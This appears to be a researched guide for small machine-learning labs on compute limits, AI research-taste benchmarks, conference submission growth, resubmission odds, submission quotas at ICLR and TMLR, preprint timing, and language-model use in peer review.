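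*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended AI research problems. A model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, which was always the same, ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 H100-hours, about as much computation as four A100s perform in a day and a half. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could match the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts, with about 43% of the experimental compute. Each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

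If that carried over to a small lab whose own judgement matched the experts', its four A100s would do the work of about nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true figure could be anywhere from about five GPUs to 17. The leading models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Measured by final score, however, progress shows no such acceleration, and doubling takes more than 14 months. The lab's rivals can use the same model, so it may save the lab a lot of GPU time without improving its chance of finishing first.

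In TasteVal the problem is already chosen, and models seem to be worse at choosing one. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to propose research using only literature available in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. This test rewards predicting what other researchers will do, so it would penalise the unusual ideas that a small lab wants. Similarly, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political economy the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

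For now, it makes sense for agents to write code, search for closely related papers and plan experiments, while people choose the problem and check the result. Students still need to do some of the routine work themselves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to a model did better on exercises while they had it, but worse once they lost it. They also warn that their agents had full access to the machine they ran on, and recommend using a separate machine with limited permissions. For the Welsh lab, that means keeping agents off any computer that holds emergency calls.

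### Who should close the gap

A lab can work around a shortage of compute, but some researchers think the field should reduce the shortage itself. *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that concentrated compute determines which questions researchers ask and which results anyone can reproduce. It calls for benchmark tracks with low compute limits, mandatory comparisons with lightweight methods, and standard reporting of compute and energy. It also argues that cheaper hardware or occasional cloud credits won't solve the problem. Trends in training costs support this, since GPUs have become much faster but the experiments companies run have grown even more.

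Reporting compute is the easiest of these norms to defend. Most of the papers that Chen and colleagues studied left out the type or number of their GPUs, so nobody can say precisely how much compute matters. Lightweight comparisons would add almost nothing to a large group's work and would show readers whether a gain needs scale. Low-compute tracks are harder to run, because organisers would have to decide whether the limit covers failed runs and whether an entrant can start from a model that a company spent millions training. A professor with thirty students could also enter thirty ideas, so the track would reduce large groups' advantage in compute but not in labour.

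Another approach, which Gusev and Bernal Neira raise as a question, is for institutions to supply computation the way they supply libraries and laboratories. The best reason to do so is that a lab with dependable access can plan research that takes years, instead of fitting it into three-month allocations. A machine with eight A100s cost just under $200,000 in 2024, so buying one for each of a thousand small labs would cost about $200 million before electricity and staff. That is less than Meta reportedly offered one researcher. But private machines sit idle between deadlines, so shared ones would make better use of the money if the queues were short.

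Others would leave the gap alone because they see industry's lead as mostly a gain. Their strongest argument is that investors pay for enormous training runs and academics can download many of the resulting models for free. A lab with four GPUs can now work with far better models than any university could have trained. This is a good argument against spending public money on copies of commercial models, but a weaker one against funding controlled experiments, which companies may have no reason to run or publish and which need much less compute than training a leading model. DatologyAI's 39 training runs, for example, would take about 29,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, less than the smallest Innovator award.

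## Submitting work when conferences are overloaded

A small lab with finished results still has to get them past reviewers, who have far more papers to read than a few years ago. Conferences have responded by limiting submissions and giving authors more reviewing to do. The limits affect most small labs less than the extra reviewing and the large role of chance in decisions.

### How many papers the conferences receive

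NeurIPS has more than doubled in five years, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML has grown faster.

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest known total | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main programme | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 24.5% |
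| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 26.6% |
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 27.4% |

Acceptance rates depend on which submissions are counted. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, which is 27.4% of all submissions but 39% of those that received a decision. Authors withdrew about 5,000 papers, many probably after poor reviews, and the chairs rejected 779 for breaking the rules (a "desk rejection"). The lower figure is more useful to a lab deciding whether to submit, because the lab doesn't yet know whether it will want to withdraw.

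Natural language processing researchers submit their papers to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared reviewing system for ACL and related conferences. ARR's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions rose from 10,518 in January to 17,087 in May. The number of qualified area chairs rose only from 1,415 to 1,424, so each had to oversee about 12 papers instead of seven.

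Hiemstra (2026) gave an unofficial figure of about 60,000 submissions for ICLR 2027 in an October social media post. ICLR's blog had published no total by late November, and submission numbers may include abstracts whose authors never uploaded a paper. If the figure is right and the conference accepts twice as many papers as in 2026, its acceptance rate will be about 18%.

A good paper's chances may fall less than that, since many of the extra papers are probably weak. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 ICLR 2027 submissions that described some of their results as placeholders or still to come. Papers like these lower the acceptance rate without taking places from anyone. But they take up reviewers' time, so the conference has to recruit less experienced reviewers, whose decisions may be less reliable.

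### The chance of acceptance over several attempts

If each submission had an independent 27% chance of acceptance, a lab that submitted a paper up to three times would have a 61% chance (1 − 0.73³) of getting it accepted. Three submissions would take about a year. But the attempts aren't independent, because a paper that one committee rejects is more likely than average to be weak.

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers tested how consistent reviewing was by sending a sample of submissions to two committees that worked separately. The committees disagreed about 26% of 166 papers in 2014 and 23% of 882 papers in 2021. In both years, each committee rejected roughly half the papers that the other accepted. Decisions were therefore much better than random selection but still depended heavily on which reviewers a paper got.

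To see what this implies for resubmission, suppose there are three kinds of paper, with an average acceptance rate of 27%:

| Kind of paper | Share of submissions | Chance per attempt | Accepted within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 75% | 98% |
| Middling | 30% | 30% | 66% |
| Weak | 50% | 6% | 17% |
| All | 100% | 27% | 48% |

The shares are invented, but they produce a realistic amount of disagreement. Two committees would disagree about 26% of these papers, compared with 39% if they accepted 27% at random. If authors resubmit rejected papers unchanged, the chance of acceptance falls from 27% on the first attempt to 18% on the second and 13% on the third. As a result, 48% of the papers get in within three attempts, compared with 61% if the chance stayed at 27%.

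A quarter of the strong papers are rejected the first time, so one rejection is weak evidence against a paper that the lab has good reason to think is strong. Of the papers rejected twice, nearly three-quarters are weak. After a second rejection, a lab should usually revise the paper substantially before resubmitting it, or choose a venue with different standards.

A lab can also miss a submission round because of timing. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 24 September for decisions, but ICLR's deadlines were 18 September for abstracts and 25 September for full papers. A lab that waited for the NeurIPS decision before preparing anything for ICLR missed the abstract deadline, and the next large general conference, ICML, usually takes papers in January.

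### Whether submission caps restrain large groups

ICLR introduced two submission quotas for 2027. Each person may be an author on at most 20 papers, and on at most one paper where no author is qualified to review. To qualify, a person needs one accepted paper at any of about two dozen listed conferences and journals. If authors exceed a quota and don't withdraw enough papers, the organisers reject the excess at random.

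ICLR's cap of 20 papers per author affects few people. In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, the conference's chairs say that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and that many of those had acceptance rates well below average. The chairs find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they feared that a tighter limit at short notice would hurt students in large groups, who don't choose how many papers their professor co-authors.

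The heads of large groups are a tiny share of authors, so even 0.2% of authors could account for a lot of papers. ICML 2026 had 76,159 authors, and 0.2% of that is about 150 people. If each were on 25 ICLR papers, a cap of 20 would remove at most 750 papers, under 4% of the 2026 total. Their groups could still submit the extra papers by splitting papers between two professors or leaving the professor's name off some. A company laboratory may have no single person on all its papers. The cap may discourage extreme cases, but it does little to reduce the advantage of a professor with 15 students over one with three.

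Random rejection can also harm co-authors who stayed within the submission limit. If a professor is on 25 papers and withdraws none, each paper has a 20% chance of rejection, including one written mostly by a student in a small lab elsewhere. *Accept More, Reject Less*, a 2025 paper, proposes choosing which papers to reject so that as many as possible survive. For example, if two professors are each on 21 papers and share one, removing the shared paper brings both within the limit, whereas random choices may remove two. *Accept More, Reject Less* reports that its method avoided up to 19% of desk rejections in tests on 11 years of ICLR submissions.

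The one-paper limit affects more people. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and about 40% of those came from authors with several such papers. The chairs desk-rejected a quarter of this group and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers, though some were excellent. They admit that the limit will constrain both established researchers from other fields and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that earlier reviewers treated badly.

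Most small machine-learning labs aren't affected by this limit, because their professor has published at a listed venue. But if the professor comes from a field like medicine or linguistics, and neither they nor their students have published at one, the whole lab can be limited to one submission, since the professor is an author on every paper. One acceptance at a listed venue lifts the limit, and the list includes the journal TMLR, which takes submissions all year.

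The chairs also acknowledge that the limit gives newcomers a reason to offer authorship to qualified researchers who did none of the work. A professor in a small lab should refuse such an offer, because accepting would be dishonest and would make them responsible for results they haven't checked.

### Quotas that count co-authors

TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* set a much tighter limit. Each author starts the year with a budget of 2, and each submission costs every author an amount that depends on how many authors it has. The rule comes from Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, who is also one of the journal's editors-in-chief. With TMLR's settings, the cost for a paper with *a* authors is:

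cost = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/aᵖ), with p ≈ 0.54

The journal chose *p* so that someone who always has eight co-authors can submit nine papers a year. Reviewers and editors get double the budget.

| Authors per paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year | Papers a year for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 18 |

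A professor with three students who each write two papers a year, with three authors per paper, would need six submissions. TMLR would allow the professor only four, or eight if the professor reviewed for the journal. A professor with thirty students at the same pace would need sixty. TMLR's quota therefore restricts a large group far more than ICLR's cap does, and usually requires only some reviewing from a small lab.

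The rule's weakness is that authors can add names to a paper so that it uses less of their budget. In the credit model Shah uses, the first of nine authors gets about 35% of the credit for a paper. Being first author on nine such papers a year therefore earns about 3.2 units of credit, compared with 2 for someone who writes alone. Setting *p* to 1 would remove this incentive, but at TMLR's budget it would allow someone with eight co-authors only five papers a year. The journal chose to let real collaborations submit more papers and to accept some risk of padded author lists.

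### Thin slicing and reviewing duties

A group can also submit more papers by dividing one piece of work among them. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, the conference's chairs, call the results "thinly sliced contributions". Under their rule, all of an author's submissions to the conference count as prior work for one another. If two are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other, and the authors must give reviewers anonymous copies. For the Welsh lab, separate papers on how a recogniser handles addresses and street names would be thin slices. A study of the recogniser's errors and a later method that reduces them would probably be two real contributions.

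The penalty puts more pressure on large groups than the rule does. If authors break the rule or submit poor AI-generated work, ICML may reject every paper by anyone listed on the offending paper, including a professor who knew nothing about it. If each paper had an independent 1% chance of containing such a violation, a professor with 20 papers would have an 18% chance of at least one, compared with 3% for a professor with three. A small lab that shares an author with a large group could have its own paper rejected because of a violation in that group, so it should ask how carefully the shared author checks papers before submission.

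Reviewing duties are heavier for small labs relative to the number of papers they submit. At ICLR 2027, each paper with a qualified author needs at least one author who has registered to review at least three papers, and anyone on three or more papers must review at least six. A professor with three papers does at least two reviews per paper. A professor with 20 papers may also do only six reviews, or 0.3 per paper, and that registration seems to cover all 20. At three reviews per paper, those 20 papers need 60 reviews. The group will contribute more if its students are also on several papers, but the rule doesn't require reviewing in proportion to submissions.

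A small lab should set aside time for reviewing, because neglecting it can get a student's paper rejected. In 2025, NeurIPS rejected 11 papers because each had a co-author who had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. ICLR can also desk-reject papers whose authors don't finish their reviews on time.

### Conference, journal or specialised venue

There is good reason to try a top conference first when a student will soon apply for jobs or when many people in the field will care about the result. In 2026, NeurIPS began asking authors to choose a contribution type, which helps small labs with less conventional papers a little. Its main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) lists five types: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, and negative results. Reviewers receive guidance on how to judge each.

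The Welsh lab could label its paper use-inspired, which covers new methods, tasks or measurements for a real use. The concept-and-feasibility type suits a risky idea that a lab has tested only at small scale, and the negative-results type gives some recognition to well-explained failures. But NeurIPS warns that it will set a high bar for both, so neither is a good way to get an unfinished paper accepted. Position papers, which argue for a view, are also hard to get accepted. NeurIPS (2025) accepted only 40 of the 496 it fully considered.

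TMLR's acceptance criteria differ from those of conferences. Its editors accept a paper if the evidence supports the claims and at least some readers would be interested, even if the contribution is modest. According to Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, the journal published 908 papers in 2024 and received about 150 submissions a month. This suggests that it accepted roughly half, although the estimate is imprecise because some papers were submitted in one year and published in the next. TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* give a target of about nine weeks for a decision on papers of up to 12 pages, but no guarantee.

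These standards suit a careful small-scale comparison, a replication, or a paper that conferences have rejected as too narrow. They won't help a paper whose experiments don't support its claims. The main disadvantage is that some hiring committees may give a TMLR paper less weight. TMLR reduced this disadvantage in October 2025 by joining a scheme that lets researchers present selected papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. A lab has to choose between a conference and TMLR, because it can't publish a conference paper first and then send TMLR a longer version.

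A specialised venue may have reviewers who understand why a problem matters. For example, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) suits a study of which people a commercial product fails. FAccT (2026) received 985 full papers, up 21.3% in a year, and introduced a revise-and-resubmit option, which lets authors fix problems without starting again elsewhere. The Welsh lab might do better with a speech conference or a medical journal if its student intends to work in one of those fields.

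Researchers in natural language processing can also avoid the busiest periods. ACL Rolling Review advises authors to submit in quieter cycles, since they can use the same set of reviews for any participating conference. Authors who do so may get more attentive reviewers and still have a chance to publish at ACL.

### When to post a preprint

On a crowded topic, a lab should usually post a preprint as soon as it trusts the results, because most of the loss from coming second seems to depend on how far behind the lab is. NeurIPS and ICLR allow preprints that name their authors. NeurIPS asks authors not to say that a preprint is under review there, and it may treat aggressive advertising of the preprint as a breach of anonymity.

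The usual rule against penalising a submission for very recent papers gives a lab only limited protection. For the May 2026 deadline, NeurIPS applied it to papers that had appeared after 1 March, a window of about nine weeks, though authors still had to cite them and compare results where feasible. A lab probably loses this protection if its paper is rejected. If a rival's paper appeared in April and NeurIPS rejected the lab's paper in September, the next conference might well treat the rival's paper as earlier work. The lab's own preprint may be older still, but the lab can't easily say so in an anonymous reply.

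The main reason to delay posting a preprint is that the names on it can influence reviewers who see it. TMLR cites ample evidence that reviewing may be biased when reviewers know who wrote a paper. A little-known lab probably gains more from anonymity than a famous one. If its topic is uncontested, like the Welsh lab's, it can wait for the decision before posting, with little risk.

Waiting to release a paper protects its idea less at ICLR, because the conference posts submissions publicly during review, without the authors' names. Rivals can read the idea but can't yet tell whom to credit. ICLR adds the names after the decision, even to rejected papers, or immediately if the authors withdraw. A lab that submits unfinished work to ICLR for feedback can't remove it later.

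### Language models and the people writing reviews

ICML 2026 tested whether rules on reviewers' use of language models affect decisions. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned a conservative or a permissive policy among a subset of papers and reviewers. Reviewers under the conservative policy couldn't use the models. Those under the permissive policy could use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

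The acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews written under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. In an anonymous survey of reviewers and area chairs afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted to using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use.

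The trial measured the effect of the rules, so it can't show what happens when a model writes the whole review. Under both policies, some reviewers broke the rules, and only 1,486 people answered the survey. Still, the result suggests that a lab doesn't need to worry much about which policy its paper gets. Authors could require the conservative policy, but then any author who also reviewed had to be willing to follow it. That commitment matters because ICML rejected papers by reviewers it caught breaking their policy.

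Researchers have complained more about what AI-assisted reviews ask for. 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a Chinese report on ICLR's latest reviews, quotes Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin as saying that AI reviewers can't tell a limitation from a fatal flaw. A model can find a hundred limitations in even the best paper, many of which can become requests for experiments. The report collects complaints from authors, who have an interest in blaming reviewers, so it can't show how common the problem is.

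### Answering a request the lab can't afford

The same report repeats a useful test for such requests, which is to ask whether fixing the problem could change the paper's main conclusion. If it couldn't, the lab can explain why in a few sentences and add the problem to the paper's limitations. If it could, the lab should run the experiment, run a smaller one that addresses the same doubt, or claim less.

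Suppose a paper claims that a training method works better than the usual one, based on tests with models of 100 million and 300 million parameters. A reviewer asks for a comparison at 7 billion, far more than the lab's four A100s can handle. The lab can train a 1-billion-parameter model with each method in under six days. If the gain is about as large as before, the lab can report it at three sizes and limit its claim to models of up to 1 billion parameters. One run of each method can't rule out luck, so the reply should compare the gain with the variation between repeated runs at 300 million. If the gain has vanished, the reviewer was right to doubt the general claim, and the lab has found out that it is false before publishing it.

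Running another experiment after submission works only if the lab's GPUs are free when the reviews arrive and the conference accepts new results in a reply. NeurIPS lets authors report new results in replies of up to 10,000 characters per review, but it doesn't let them revise the paper, and it bases its decision on the original submission. ICLR lets authors revise the paper during the discussion, so a lab that expects to need one more experiment has a better chance of using it there.

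The lab should address its reply to the area chair as well as the reviewer. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes a pilot, begun in 2026, in which area chairs write an initial assessment before authors respond. Under the handbook, they should identify the questions that could change the decision, steer authors away from unreasonable requests for experiments, and remember that not every paper needs extensive computation. If an area chair hasn't ruled out an impossible request, a small lab can politely refer to that guidance.

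One clear reply to reviewers with the decisive result probably helps a paper more than several rounds of persuasion. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a discussion, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private.

Reviewers' likely requests are easier to handle if a lab identifies them before submitting. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck et al., 2026) announced that ICLR authors could get free, private feedback from a Google AI tool for one week in September 2026. When ICML offered the tool, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said it had prompted them to run new experiments. Some of the people who wrote the announcement work for Google, and satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. A lab can get similar criticism from any good model or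 from a colleague in another group. It should do so at least a month before the deadline, to leave time for about ten runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on four A100s.
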